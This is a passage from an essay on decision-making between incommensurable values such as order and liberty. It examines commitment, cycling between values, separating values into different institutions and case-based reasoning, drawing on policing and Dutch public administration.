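The charge is partly true of Raz's account. Nora has reasons for becoming a musician, but none for becoming a musician *rather than* a lawyer. She would still be choosing for reasons, and if the careers are unranked, nobody else could supply the missing one. She could permissibly toss a coin, but she would then have to stick with the result, since somebody who tossed a coin every morning would have neither career. Philosophy Break's *Ruth Chang on Making Difficult Life Decisions* explains Chang's similar contrast between committing oneself and drifting, in which a person lets circumstances decide and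 never commits to anything.

Chang faces a dilemma about the moment of commitment. If Nora commits to music for a reason, her reasons had not run out, and if she commits for no reason, her commitment looks as arbitrary as the toss. Chang can accept that Nora commits for no reason and say that the reason her commitment creates matters only afterwards. This is a fair answer for a career, which lasts decades, but it helps less with an officer who has ten seconds to decide whether to search someone.

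Specification is less open to the charge because other people can check whether the new wording still serves the original end and whether the chief applies it when he dislikes the result. More than one specification may pass these tests. The bioethicist Tom Beauchamp, in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms*, argues that a judgement is not arbitrary as long as it stays within the demands of principles, even when one principle overrides another. By that standard, the chief has discretion only within those demands.

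### When a group has to choose

Unlike Nora, who mostly bears the consequences of her own choice, a public body that chooses between unranked options imposes the consequences on other people. In *The Right Balance*, Boot (2016) discusses residents near Heathrow Airport who complained to the European Court of Human Rights about the noise of night flights. The judges had to balance the residents' privacy against the economic benefits of the flights. They could have avoided weighing the two if privacy had absolute priority or if the flights had brought only a negligible benefit, but Boot thinks neither was the case. He argues that over a wide range of amounts, no quantity of economic benefit equals a given loss of privacy. If so, the "right balance" the court sought would not exist, and the result would depend heavily on the judges' own opinions.

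Warner, in *Does incommensurability matter?*, considers a town council that must cut funding for either the police or the schools. If it cuts school funding, the schools' supporters will ask why the reasons for funding the police were better. If the reasons cannot be compared, the council has no answer, and Warner thinks a democratic government owes them one. He proposes that citizens instead ask what kind of society they want to be. Suppose a polluting industry would bring great economic benefits but also put lead in the drinking water, which would mentally disable one infant in every thousand in a small area. Warner would have citizens ask whether they want their collective identity to include a willingness to disable infants for economic gain.

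This is close to Chang's idea of commitment, applied to a whole society, but a society has no single will. If a council votes five to four to be a city that puts order first, the vote commits the city's budget but gives the four dissenting members no new reason to value order. Nor does it give one to the civil liberties lawyer, who never had a vote. When the majority speaks of "our identity", it may be describing only the people who voted with it.

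Raz's account requires less of a group. The council could tell the supporters of the schools that their case was no weaker, that both options were eligible, and that a fair vote decided between them. This does not give Warner the better reasons he asked for, but if there are none, it is more honest than presenting a calculation as if it had found them. The losers could still ask for assurance that the same side will not win every time, and taking turns is one way to provide it. Specification also suits a group, because members can debate and amend a text without sharing a will. But they may disagree about the wording for the same reasons they disagreed about the searches.

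Groups are also more vulnerable to the money pump than Nora is. In the discussion of Petersen's post, one participant treats a group of agents who accept only changes that make none of them worse off as having incomplete preferences. A council divided between police and schools may be like this, leaving many budgets unranked. One year it dismisses 20 officers to hire teachers. After an election it dismisses the teachers, but recruitment and training have become more expensive and it can afford only 18 officers. Every member agrees that 20 officers for the same money would have been better. Thornley's policy would have prevented the loss, but the council could follow it only if it kept a record of what it had turned down and treated its predecessors' choices as its own. A new majority elected to reverse those choices may see no reason to treat them that way.

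## When does it make sense to serve one value now and another later?

Thacher and Rein (2004) argue in *Managing value conflict in public policy* that a government can rationally serve one value for a time and then turn to another. On this view, governments can have good reason to reverse course, as they often do, even though it usually looks like confusion. The council that switched between police officers and teachers is one example.

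### Alternatives to balancing

Public policy scholars had usually assumed that governments respond to value conflicts by *balancing*, which means giving each value a weight and choosing the policy with the best total. This requires a rate of exchange between the values. In a cost-benefit analysis, the weights are sums of money. A police chief would put a price on an assault and another on an unjustified search, forecast how many of each every plan would produce, and choose the plan with the lowest total cost.

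Thacher and Rein accept that officials sometimes balance values, but deny that balancing is the only rational response. De Graaf reports in *Value-Based Governance* that they studied how people handled conflicts in crime, retirement and refugee policy, and found three other strategies. Officials alternate between values (cycling), make a separate institution responsible for each value (firewalls), or compare the case with similar past ones (casuistry). Thacher and Rein argue that each strategy can be rational in some institutional settings, so policymakers can choose rationally without treating values as commensurable.

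Officials also have wasteful habits, so their use of a strategy does not show that it is rational. Thacher and Rein's defence of cycling relies on philosophical work that treats rationality partly as judgement about what suits a particular time and place. Their claim that cycling can be rational in some circumstances is modest, because the same might be true of almost any strategy. It is more useful to know which circumstances those are, and a little arithmetic helps a lot in identifying them.

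### How a cycle works

Suppose the chief responds to a run of assaults by concentrating on order. His officers search more people and assaults fall, but complaints pile up and residents stop talking to the police. Resistance grows until the council tells him to repair relations with the neighbourhood. Searches become rarer, assaults creep up again, and victims start to complain. De Graaf reports that many police departments face this tension between crime control and community relations. He also quotes the policy scholar Jenny Stewart, who similarly explains repeated reversals in criminal justice by saying that tough policies overfill the jails and lenient ones lead to a conservative backlash.

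The political scientist Michael Lipsky described a similar problem in welfare offices, which have to give people individual treatment on a mass basis. An office that processes claims cheaply will overlook unusual circumstances. When this causes a scandal, the government tells staff to pay more attention to individual cases. That costs more, and eventually someone decides to make the office efficient again.

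Cycling can prevent paralysis, because officials pursuing two conflicting aims at once may do nothing. It also lets them concentrate on one problem long enough to find new ways of solving it. The police might spend a year devoted to order learning where and when most assaults happen, then a year devoted to liberty learning to write down their grounds for each search. If they keep both practices, they can begin the next year of order with fewer and better-aimed searches. Thacher and Rein call this progress towards both values "spiraling". De Graaf warns that the spiral can also go downwards, because an organisation that gets better at serving one value may get worse at serving the other.

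Alternating between two values raises both over time only if each gains more when favoured than it loses when neglected. Suppose a city scores order and liberty separately, and both start at 50. Each year the police favour one value, which gains 10 points, and the neglected value loses either 4 or 12.

| | Order (neglect costs 4) | Liberty (neglect costs 4) | Order (neglect costs 12) | Liberty (neglect costs 12) |
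|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After a year of order | 60 | 46 | 60 | 38 |
| After a year of liberty | 56 | 56 | 48 | 48 |

Both values rise by 6 points over the cycle if each loses 4 points while neglected, and both fall by 2 if each loses 12. The city can tell whether cycling has served both values by comparing order now with order two years ago, and doing the same for liberty. It doesn't need a common unit for them, because it never compares a point of order with a point of liberty.

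If one value recovers more slowly, it needs more time. Let order gain g₁ in a year when the police favour it and lose l₁ in a year when they neglect it, and let g₂ and l₂ be the same figures for liberty. After m years of order and n years of liberty, both values are higher if

m·g₁ > n·l₁ and n·g₂ > m·l₂,

which is the same as

l₁/g₁ < m/n < g₂/l₂.

Suppose order still gains 10 points in a year that favors order and loses 4 in a year that favors liberty, but officers are slow to drop the habit of searching people, so liberty gains only 6 points in a liberty year and loses 8 in an order year. For both values to rise over time, the ratio of order years to liberty years must be between 0.4 and 0.75. One year of each would leave liberty 2 points lower after every cycle. One year of order followed by two of liberty would raise order by 2 points and liberty by 4.

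Cycling between values becomes much harder as more values are added. Suppose each value is given priority for one year of the cycle, gaining 10 points in that year and losing 4 in every other year. With three values, each ends the cycle 2 points higher, but with four, each ends it 2 points lower.

### Sequential attention and alternating structures

The idea that organisations deal with their goals in turn predates Thacher and Rein's paper. Jonaityte and Warglien's *Attention and Organizations* summarises Richard Cyert and James March's classic 1963 account. People with a stake in an organisation usually have conflicting goals, so they cannot agree on one stable, consistent set of objectives. The organisation may instead attend to the goals one after another. A factory under pressure both to keep production smooth and to satisfy customers might deal with production first and customers later.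 Cyert and March called this the "quasi-resolution of conflict", since the goals still conflict.

They offered sequential attention as an alternative to the standard view, in which members of an organisation make side payments until they agree on a common objective. A side payment works only if the recipient accepts it, and the civil liberties lawyer will not. Sequential attention doesn't require such agreement. But the evidence on it was long limited. In *A Behavioral Perspective on Attention Allocation Among Multiple Goals*, Hu (2012) noted that empirical studies had looked at two goals at most, whereas a city has dozens.

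*Being Efficiently Fickle* (Nickerson and Zenger, 2002) argues that an organisation may have reason to alternate between two structures even when nothing around it changes. Many structures come only in distinct types, such as centralised and decentralised. If the best result lies between what the two types deliver once they have settled, switching back and forth may come closer to it than keeping either one. The paper also finds that inertia, which other theorists regarded as a threat to an organisation's survival, can make switching more efficient.

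To see how inertia could help, suppose a police department can organise its officers into central squads, where they eventually spend 10 per cent of their time with residents, or neighbourhood teams, where they eventually spend 50 per cent. The city wants 30 per cent. Habits change slowly, so each year officers move only half of the remaining distance towards the new figure. If the department switches between the two structures every year, the share will eventually swing between about 23 and 37 per cent, whereas it would jump between 10 and 50 per cent if officers changed their habits overnight. Switching every second year would widen the swing to between 18 and 42 per cent but halve the number of reorganisations.

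*Sailing into the wind* (Boumgarden, Nickerson and Zenger, 2012) compared alternating between exploration (looking for new products and methods) and exploitation (making the most of existing ones) with pursuing both at once, which management scholars call *ambidexterity*. *Building Ambidexterity Into an Organization*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a form of ambidexterity in which employees decide for themselves how to divide their time between current customers and new ones. Boumgarden and colleagues examined well-known cases from the research on both approaches, which suggested that alternating may give better long-run performance, and that ambidexterity brings a further benefit when a firm uses it within a longer period devoted mainly to one aim.

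This evidence is encouraging but weak, because two of the three researchers had devised the theory and well-known cases may not be typical. Firms can judge exploration and exploitation by their effect on a single measure, such as profit, but a city has no such measure for order and liberty.

### Is cycling a slower way of balancing?

In the example above, the chief gave one year to order and two to liberty because liberty recovered more slowly. This does not mean that the chief counted liberty for twice as much, and a chief who cared more about order might choose the same schedule. But sometimes more than one schedule would work. Two years of order followed by three of liberty would also raise both values, with order gaining 8 points and liberty 2, whereas the shorter cycle favoured liberty. To choose between the two schedules, the chief has to decide which value matters more or find some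 other way to choose.

Nickerson and Zenger's argument gives the critic more support. They assume that the organisation already knows what mix it wants and lacks only a structure that delivers it. A city that wants its officers to spend 30 per cent of their time with residents has already decided how to balance the values, and alternation is just a way of achieving that balance. The argument therefore does not show that alternation is rational for people who cannot agree on a mix.

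Officials may also trade values off without deciding to. *Invisible Trade-Offs of Public Values* (Steenhuisen and van Eeten, 2008) explains how Dutch Railways copes with conflicting values without making trade-offs, though the title suggests that some happen anyway, unseen. Similarly, a department that puts order first this year may never discuss how much liberty it is giving up.

### Damage that a later period cannot repair

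Cycling assumes that a neglected value can recover. If liberty never regains what it loses, g₂ is zero and no schedule works.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which de Graaf describes in detail, shows how serious this can be. In the early 2010s the Dutch tax authority paid out benefits before checking claims. A gang encouraged Bulgarians to register at Dutch addresses and claim money they had no right to, and the claimants had gone home before anyone checked. After an outcry, the government hired 200 people to do extra checks, and a strict new law took effect in January 2014. A parent who made any mistake had to repay the whole benefit, and the law made no exception for hardship. Between 2013 and 2019 the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and by one estimate the authorities removed 1,675 children from their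 homes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

A later government's repayments cannot undo the years a child spent away from home. The correction also came very late. In September 2014 an official in the tax authority circulated the files of families for whom the policy had had "painful outcomes". The team leader asked for legal advice, and the lawyers told him that everything was legal. A draft proposal to limit repayments never reached the minister, apparently because another fraud case was in the news and officials thought the timing was wrong. The highest administrative court almost always ruled against parents who appealed. Cycling between values depends on resistance to end each period, and these parents had too little power to resist effectively.

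De Graaf, following the public administration scholar Joop Koppenjan, classifies the policy as a bias strategy, in which one value prevails and officials stop attending to the other. But he also mentions the scandal when discussing cycling in social security. The first half of a cycle looks just like a bias while it is happening. One safeguard, which Thacher and Rein suggest in a different context, is to set a minimum level of attention for each value. A hardship clause would have set such a minimum for the parents.

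The civil liberties lawyer has a more basic objection if she thinks that each unjustified search wrongs the person searched, because more liberty for other people next year does not make up for that wrong. If she only wanted as few unjustified searches as possible over ten years, she could accept a year of putting order first, provided it taught the police to search fewer people afterwards.

### Switching costs and unequal treatment

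In *Competing Public Values*, a thesis on how utility companies cope with conflicting demands, Steenhuisen (2009) notes that scholars often associate cycling with high transaction costs. Staff need retraining, managers need new targets, and people lose time working out what the organisation now expects of them. Suppose each switch takes 4 points off both values. In the first example, where both rose by 6 points every two years, two switches would turn the gain into a loss of 2. If each period lasted two years, both values would rise by 12 over four years before subtracting the losses from switching, and by 4 after. But liberty would then fall to 42 or lower before it began to recover, so longer periods reduce the losses from switching but let the neglected value fall further.

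Some theorists doubt that organisations can manage such changes at all. *New frontiers in strategic management of organizational change* (Nickerson and Silverman, 2009) describes an extreme version of inertia theory in which firms rarely change successfully and those with the wrong structure die out. Nickerson and Zenger's argument depends on old habits fading slowly, but also on the reorganisation working. A police department will not die out if a reorganisation fails, but it may spend years with a structure that serves neither value well.

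Cycling also treats people differently depending on when they arrive. An officer might search one teenager in the park in a year when order takes priority, then leave another alone a year later for exactly the same behaviour. This is reasonable to defend when the burden is small and the periods are short, since laws change all the time and regular visitors will live through both periods. The defence is much weaker in criminal justice, where someone who receives a ten-year sentence in a tough period may spend most of a lenient one in prison. The government could review old sentences whenever the policy changes, but that would add to the cost of switching.

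### Cycles that nobody chose

Cycling between values is often unplanned. De Graaf thinks it tends to emerge from a series of choices, so researchers will probably find it only by following an issue for years. Steenhuisen cites the organisation theorist David Hickson and colleagues, who thought an organisation's competing values could be so numerous and complex that cycling was inevitable. In *Value Conflict and Policy Change*, Stewart (2006) builds on Thacher and Rein's work and argues that many patterns of stability and change occur because governments need to choose between values without causing disruption.

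Steenhuisen also describes a more cynical cycle, drawing on work by Alan Fiske and Philip Tetlock on taboo trade-offs. Every government has to limit what it spends on people's safety, but voters may punish a leader who admits doing so. The opposition exposes the trade-off, wins the election and benefits from the savings its predecessors made, until the next opposition does the same to it.

It is hard to call such a cycle rational, even if every politician in it acts for understandable reasons. An unplanned cycle is also more likely to make things worse with each turn. A new administration may scrap its predecessors' methods because it associates them with the wrong value, so the police forget where the assaults happened or stop recording their grounds for searches. Policy may swing back only after a scandal, however much harm has already been done by neglecting the other value.

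A police chief who plans to alternate between values can do better by announcing what will end each period. A fixed date is simple, but officers who dislike the new emphasis can wait it out. He could instead promise to change course once upheld complaints pass a set number. That requires an honest count of complaints during a year devoted to order, and officers whose promotion depends on reducing assaults have little reason to keep one.

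## Does giving each value to a separate institution settle the conflict?

A police chief who wants an honest count of complaints can give the job to people whose promotion doesn't depend on assault figures. He could go further and make them responsible for liberty in general, leaving his patrol officers to concentrate on order. This would be a firewall, one of the alternatives to balancing that Thacher and Rein describe.

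### How a firewall works

Suppose the city puts the civil liberties lawyer in charge of a new office that reviews searches and investigates complaints. The commander still runs the patrols but is now accountable only for assaults. Neither of them has to decide any longer how much liberty a given fall in assaults is worth. If a journalist asks the commander about complaints, he can refer the question to the lawyer. De Graaf gives a similar example of an official who chooses the efficient option and explains that integrity is mainly someone else's responsibility.

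A firewall gives both values a defender all the time, whereas cycling might leave liberty without one during a year devoted to order. A firewall also suits people who refuse to trade one value for another. The lawyer may lose a dispute with the commander, but neither of them has to agree to an exchange.

### Why separation might help

The welfare researchers Litwak and Hylton made an early case for separation in 1961. As Thacher summarises it in *Conflicting Values in Community Policing*, they thought that society gives some functions to different organisations because nobody can reconcile the values behind them, and that it can pursue all of these values at once only by keeping them apart. An organisation that had to serve several of these values would most likely ignore some of them. Their example was the police-run newspapers of totalitarian states, which tended to sacrifice free expression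 to security.

Litwak and Hylton asked how a society maintains what they called "socially approved conflict", and they did not expect separation to end it. They treated coordination between organisations as a problem in its own right, and their theory of it used four factors: how much the organisations depend on one another, how aware they are of this dependence, how far they have standardised their activities, and how many of them there are.

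The philosopher Elijah Millgram defended separation from the decision-maker's point of view. He argued that too many competing considerations overwhelm our ability to reason, and that we can seldom weigh goals drawn at random against one another. Society can help by giving people choices that each involve only a few considerations, all of which they are able to reconcile. An officer who has ten seconds to decide whether to search someone has time to ask whether she has grounds for suspicion, but not to estimate the effect on residents' trust and next year's assault figures as well.

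The political scientist James Q. Wilson made a similar argument about management. He thought workers can make subtle and realistic judgements about a coherent set of tasks, but do not want to hear "on the one hand this, on the other hand that" when they ask what their job is. In his view, if an agency neglects one of its tasks, a wise executive will give that task to another agency or create a new agency for it.

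None of these arguments shows that the values lack a common unit. A monist could accept Wilson's advice, because people who do one job well may serve a single basic value better than people who do two jobs badly. The newspaper example shows what can happen to a value when it is left to a powerful organisation with little use for it, but it doesn't show that no organisation could serve both values. Millgram's limit on deliberation also applies to whoever designs the institutions, who must consider everything the officials can ignore.

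### What happened when police worked with their neighbours

American police reform in the 1990s made institutions less separate. Under community policing, which became federal policy in 1994, police departments were meant to work closely with neighbourhood groups, landlords, businesses and other public agencies, each with its own priorities.

Thacher used eleven case studies of these reforms, six of which he had written himself. The researchers conducted about 350 ninety-minute interviews and spent about 150 hours observing patrols and meetings. Thacher then searched the material for every conflict between police and community groups. The two most common were over what "public safety" means and how much authority officers should use. The cities were deliberately varied, not a representative sample, so the study can't show how common such conflicts are. Its strength is its detailed account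 of how they arose and what the departments did.

In Albany, New York, Deputy Chief Robert Grebert expected residents to ask for help with burglary, robbery, rape and murder. Instead they complained about boom boxes and drug dealers on the corner. Harold Rubin, a neighbourhood leader, recalled telling an officer years earlier about a motorcycle parked on the pavement. The officer asked whether Rubin was trying to tell him how to do his job.

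The department eventually trained its officers in the "broken windows" theory, which holds that small signs of disorder attract serious crime. This gave an officer who cared only about serious crime a reason to care about a bag of rubbish left out on the wrong night. Rubin's group developed a strong relationship with its foot patrol officers, one of whom agreed to ticket cars that blocked pedestrian crossings.

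Under this solution, residents wanted orderly streets as an end in themselves, while the police accepted them as a way to prevent robberies. The agreement would be at risk if officers stopped believing that order had this effect, and some of the arguments for it were already weak. One manager, for example, said that bicycle thefts mattered because a murderer might steal a bicycle to get away.

Most departments created a new firewall inside the organisation. All but Knoxville's set up special units for community relations, whose patrol officers spent much of their time on minor disorder. In Portland, Oregon, a central division pursued the bigger drug dealers, while small precinct units dealt with street dealers and crack houses. One precinct manager said that his officers routinely spent hours searching the rubbish in a basement for crumbs of crack, and that the central division would not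 want to do this. Then budget cuts closed the precinct units, and he worried that nobody would respond to the residents' complaints.

Lowell, Massachusetts, expanded its police force by about half in four years so that its new neighbourhood units would not take officers away from emergency work. Officers in patrol cars still thought their colleagues in the neighbourhoods were doing unimportant and sometimes disruptive work. Thacher found internal conflict in every case where a department had divided itself this way. He suggested this may be because the department as a whole was pursuing several values while each officer still pursued only one.

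A special unit helps less with the second conflict, because the officer who makes a stop also decides how much authority to use. In Casa Blanca, a mostly Latino neighbourhood of Riverside, California, residents had long accused the police of harassment. Lieutenant Jerry Carroll brought in officers willing to make a fresh start, and gave up the crackdowns on minor offences that the police had used in response to earlier crime waves. Chief Ken Fortier rewrote the complaints procedure and reviewed the rules on police dogs, vehicle pursuits and search warrants. After a clash with a crowd in 1993, he concluded that his officers had not used unnecessary force, but disciplined one for a vulgar remark. A few months later, people were publicly describing relations as the best either side could remember.

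Many Riverside officers thought the reforms went too far. One said investigators would uphold just about any complaint, so officers avoided work that produces complaints. The police union turned on Fortier, who left soon afterwards under heavy pressure. According to Thacher, the managers in Casa Blanca knew their restraint might limit some crime control, and they saw the central question as how much liberty to trade for how much order. They had gone back to balancing the two values because no firewall separated them.

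Knoxville, Tennessee, held annual planning sessions that drew hundreds of people, but few were Black. Surveys found that Black residents deeply distrusted the police. In 1997 officers shot and killed Juan Lorenzo Daniels, a Black man who had threatened to kill himself and who, according to the police, lunged at them with a hunting knife. About 350 residents protested at a council meeting. Several months later the chief and the mayor agreed to set up a civilian review board, a separate institution to check how officers used their authority. Thacher's study was too early to show whether the board restored any trust.

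Thacher did not want the police to give up their special concern with serious crime, because no other institution pursues it in quite the same way. But he thought that partnerships had not overloaded officers as badly as Millgram's and Wilson's arguments suggest. The Riverside revolt suggests he was a little too optimistic. Officers there could apparently understand both values, but many did not accept that restraint was part of their job.

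### Separate regulators for trains and electricity

Dutch utilities went through nearly the opposite reform. From the 1990s the government withdrew from running these services, separated train companies from track managers, and set up new oversight bodies, many responsible for a single objective such as safety or price. For *Competing public values*, Steenhuisen studied the national train company, the rail infrastructure manager and an electricity network company in 2006 and 2007. He drew on 126 interviews and observed 25 working shifts and meetings.

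The regulators had the kind of firewalls that Wilson recommended. When Steenhuisen asked them about conflicts between their objectives, most said that setting priorities was a job for politicians. But in a sample of parliamentary questions about the railways, nine out of ten concerned a single demand. Ministers mostly got involved after something had gone wrong. The electricity supply had been more than 99.99 per cent reliable for ten years, yet no minister had ever decided whether slightly lower reliability would be acceptable for lower prices.

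A new rule about train doors shows how institutions can leave a conflict between values unaddressed. After a safety inspection, trains could leave a station only once all their doors had closed. Each departure took slightly longer, and over a year the delays reduced punctuality by 1.5 per cent. The ministry then criticised the company for the delays and suggested other safety measures. This left the company to deal with both the demand for safety and the demand for punctuality.

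Steenhuisen found trade-offs throughout the three companies, even at the railway that he and van Eeten had described as coping without them. Few interviewees recognised these choices as trade-offs. Planners wrote separate instructions for each value, and the instructions conflicted when staff tried to follow them all. Train staff, for example, had to choose between leaving people on an overcrowded platform and running an overcrowded train. Most interviewees called safety an absolute priority, but front-line workers routinely made choices that affected it, usually without guidance from their managers.

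Much of the conflict moved down to the staff with the least time to think about it, instead of up to the politicians as the regulators had assumed. Millgram wanted social structure to prevent this.

The separation also made it harder to learn. Managers rarely told front-line staff whether the staff's choices had been good, and some regulators admitted they hardly ever heard how their policies had worked out. Splitting up the railways cut links between traffic controllers, and one manager compared the result to "a muscle that first has been cut and then contracts". In the park, the commander's officers would learn where assaults happen, and the lawyer's staff would learn which searches cause resentment. Unless they shared what they knew, neither would find a way to prevent assaults with fewer searches.

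A firewall can stop officials from choosing an option that would serve both values better. The Dutch government wanted to reduce train noise, but European rules restricted subsidies for train companies, so it gave the money to the track manager. The money paid for measures such as noise barriers, and no one first asked whether quieter wheels would reduce noise more for the same amount.

The arrangement had advantages, however. Regulators with one objective could defend it firmly, and were perhaps harder for the industry to win over. The companies' performance figures remained good while Steenhuisen was studying them. He feared that a growing number of instructions would gradually destroy the judgement front-line staff relied on, but he presented this as a future risk and could not confirm it from his figures.

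*The Netherlands*, a chapter on two large Dutch road and water projects, offers similar evidence. Private companies designed, built, financed and maintained the works under long contracts. In the less successful project, the parties tried to keep their responsibilities strictly divided, but this did not resolve their conflicts. In the other, the parties concentrated on building a resilient partnership. The chapter recommends learning and adapting over building firewalls. Two projects are limited evidence, since they could have differed in many other ways, and partners who are already quarrelling have more reason to insist on the exact terms of a contract.

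### Who draws the line and settles the clashes?

Dividing values between institutions does not reduce the number of conflicts. Ten values form 45 pairs, any of which might conflict. If a city gives two values to each of five departments, 5 pairs fall within departments and 40 fall between them. Each official has an easier job, but somebody still has to deal with the conflicts between departments.

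Somebody also has to decide which institution a question belongs to, and that decision already goes some way towards answering the question. Gilley, who writes about dividing policy between democratic and technocratic decision-making, argues that treating the two as separate "spheres" requires some way of interpreting which notion of justice applies to a particular issue. Singapore's prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, rejected a casino in 1970 because he thought it would corrupt the city's morals, but the government was considering casinos again in 2004. If a casino is mainly a matter of public morals, the decision seems to belong to the citizens or their representatives. If it is mainly a matter of tourism and tax revenue, economists have a better claim to it.

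Giving each value to a separate institution works best when each can do most of its work without the other's consent. A newspaper can criticize the police without their permission, and the police can investigate a burglary without the newspaper's. But a search in the park affects order and liberty at once, so the lawyer's office cannot protect a teenager from an unjustified search unless it can restrain the commander's officers or punish them afterwards.

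The city therefore has to decide what happens when the two offices disagree, and the rule it chooses affects how much weight each value gets. If the lawyer can veto any search policy, liberty has almost absolute priority in the park. If she can only advise, the commander will probably win most disputes, whatever the city says about the importance of liberty. The city could let the two offices bargain, but the lawyer would refuse to accept searches in return for anything the commander could offer.

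It could also refer each dispute to the chief. He would face the same choice as before, but he would hear the case for each value from somebody who believes in it. This helps him only if both offices can make their case properly. A commander with 300 officers and a team of crime analysts can produce a forecast for every proposal, while a lawyer with two investigators may still be working through last year's complaints. Portland's precinct drug units lost their funding without having lost an argument about what public safety means.

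## Can past cases guide a choice that principles leave open?

A police chief who has heard both the commander and the civil liberties lawyer still needs a way to decide between them. Thacher and Rein's remaining alternative to balancing is *casuistry*. The chief looks for similar cases that people have already judged and asks how the new one differs. He doesn't need to assign values to an assault and a search, or rank liberty and order in general.

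Catholic theologians developed casuistry into an elaborate method, and the French philosopher Blaise Pascal gave the word a bad reputation when he attacked their excuses in the 17th century. According to Luna, in *Reflexiones sobre los casos y la casuística en bioética*, the method was forgotten after that. The bioethicist Albert Jonsen and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin revived it in 1988 with their book *The Abuse of Casuistry*.

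### From clear cases to doubtful ones

Jonsen and Toulmin start from *paradigm cases*, in which almost everyone is sure of the right answer. A paradigm creates a presumption about similar cases, which unusual circumstances can rebut. Lying to a customer about a car's brakes is clearly wrong, so there is a presumption against lying, but lying is justified when a gunman asks where his victim is hiding. Cases are hard when a paradigm fits only partly, or when two paradigms support opposite answers. The casuist then compares the new case with each paradigm. Once she has judged it, others can use it as a closer comparison for later cases.

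Jonsen (1991), in *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics*, uses three terms to describe reasoning from cases. *Morphology* is the study of a single case's structure, including the arguments that any case of its kind will raise. *Taxonomy* places the case in a series of similar ones, so that its likeness to the paradigm case can guide the judgement. *Kinetics* is how one case changes people's judgement of others, sometimes until an exception becomes a paradigm itself.

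Gaffney, in *Principles, First or Last?*, a review of the book, thought its best historical chapters were about usury, equivocation and killing to avenge an insult. The history of usury shows how a taxonomy of cases grows. Medieval moralists condemned lenders who charged a needy neighbour for a loan. Many casuists later decided that a merchant who lent out his trading capital could ask for compensation, because he gave up a profit he would otherwise have made. They treated this as a separate kind of loan and still condemned charging the needy.

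Immanuel Kant gave examples a much smaller role. As *The Power of Example* explains, he thought a person deciding what to do should test her principle against the Categorical Imperative, which requires her to act only on principles she could will everyone to follow. Examples could help her understand that requirement beforehand, but she would not use them to decide.

### How much force may an officer use?

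American police departments have written increasingly strict rules on force since the 1970s. Thacher (2020) argues in *The Learning Model of Use of Force Reviews* that, apart from a few flat prohibitions such as the ban on warning shots, most of the judgements officers make are hard to reduce to such rules. Two of his examples can serve as paradigms that both the commander and the lawyer could accept. Officers may quickly use deadly force against a mass shooter, and they may not use a Taser on someone who is only passively resisting, such as a protester who sits down and refuses to move.

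The death of James Chasse in Portland, Oregon, in 2006 is much harder to judge. Officers saw Chasse behaving erratically near a bus stop and thought he was on drugs, but he was having a schizophrenic episode. They later found him hunched in front of a tree and suspected that he was urinating or injecting himself. When they approached, he ran. An officer 100 pounds heavier chased him and knocked him to the pavement.

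| | Mass shooter | Sitting protester | Chasse, before the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected offence | Murder | Obstruction | Urinating in public or using drugs |
| Danger to others | Extreme | None | None apparent |
| Response to police | Keeps shooting | Stays where he is | Runs away |
| Cost of waiting | More deaths | Delay | He may escape |

Portland's training division reviews such incidents by breaking them into their key moments. This suits a casuist, because each moment may resemble a different case. When the officer knocked Chasse down, the case was closest to the protester's. Unlike the protester, Chasse was running away, which would matter greatly if he had just stabbed somebody. But letting him escape would have put nobody in obvious danger, so the presumption against force likely to injure him seems to stand. The officers' ignorance of his illness bears more on how much we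 should blame them than on whether the chase was worth the risk.

On the ground, Chasse kicked the officers and bit two of them. Three officers punched and kicked him, and one used a Taser although the sergeant had told him not to. This moment looks more like self-defence, which creates a presumption in favour of some force, but it fits only partly because the officers had started the struggle. Under Portland's rules, officers were not to create the need for force recklessly, and a reviewer would have to decide whether these officers had done so.

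Chasse was bleeding and had briefly lost consciousness. Paramedics found his vital signs normal and said he could go to jail, but also offered to take him to hospital. The officers drove him to the jail, where he lost consciousness again and the nurses refused to admit him. The closest paradigm case is a prisoner who may be badly hurt, and little would have been lost by sending Chasse to hospital first. The best argument against sending him there is that the paramedics had cleared him for jail.

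The commander and the lawyer might agree about the chase and the hospital but disagree about the struggle. Their dispute would then be much narrower than the one about order and liberty, and they could look for other cases in which officers had to defend themselves in a fight they had started.

### Agreement without shared reasons

Jonsen and Toulmin had seen a group work in this way. In the 1970s Congress set up a national commission on research with human subjects, and both men took part in its work. Its tasks included recommending when researchers could experiment on children and prisoners. Five of the eleven commissioners were scientists, and the others included lawyers and theologians. Toulmin (1982) recalled in *Equity and Principles* that one observer joked that a vote of six to five would now decide matters of eternal principle, and that many people expected the commissioners to argue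 endlessly.

The commissioners came close to agreement on almost everything, including quite detailed recommendations, as long as they took one class of difficult cases at a time and compared it with clearer ones. They never split into scientists and non-scientists. But when they asked which principles justified their conclusions, the Catholics cited Catholic principles and the humanists cited humanist ones. Toulmin noticed that they were surer of their shared judgements than of these principles, and concluded that the judgements did not rest on the principles. He thought principles mainly connected each commissioner's judgements to his or her other beliefs.

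This conclusion goes further than the evidence. People who speak a language well often explain its grammar badly, yet still follow its rules. The commissioners may likewise have relied on shared principles even though they could not agree on how to state them. Beauchamp points out that the commission eventually published a set of principles in its *Belmont Report*. The report used respect for persons to support rules on informed consent, beneficence to support the weighing of risks and benefits, and justice to support the fair selection of subjects. It is compatible with Toulmin's account, since a Catholic and a humanist can both accept respect for persons while explaining it differently. But it shows that the commissioners agreed on more than individual cases. The Institute of Medicine's *Public Moral Discourse* (1995) argues that the way ethics commissions reason differs only superficially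 from moral philosophy, properly understood.

Unanimity can also have other causes. Benjamin (1995), in *The Value of Consensus*, treats Toulmin's commission as an example of what John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people reach the same conclusion from different starting points. He distinguishes this from compromise, in which people endorse a recommendation that they still think is partly wrong. For instance, a British committee on embryo research recommended allowing it for up to 14 days after fertilisation, roughly midway between the positions of members who wanted to forbid it and members who wanted more freedom. Advisory commissions also have a motive to agree, because they can only persuade, and a divided report is less persuasive. Toulmin's impression that the commissioners were confident of their judgements deserves some weight because he was there, but he was a single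 witness and later wrote a book defending the method.

Courts offer much more evidence. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) calls agreements like the commission's *incompletely theorized*. He means that judges can agree on who wins a case, and on a narrow reason for it, without agreeing on any general theory. For example, people support laws protecting endangered species because they feel an obligation to nature, because they want stable ecosystems, or because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. A judge can apply such a law without choosing among these reasons.

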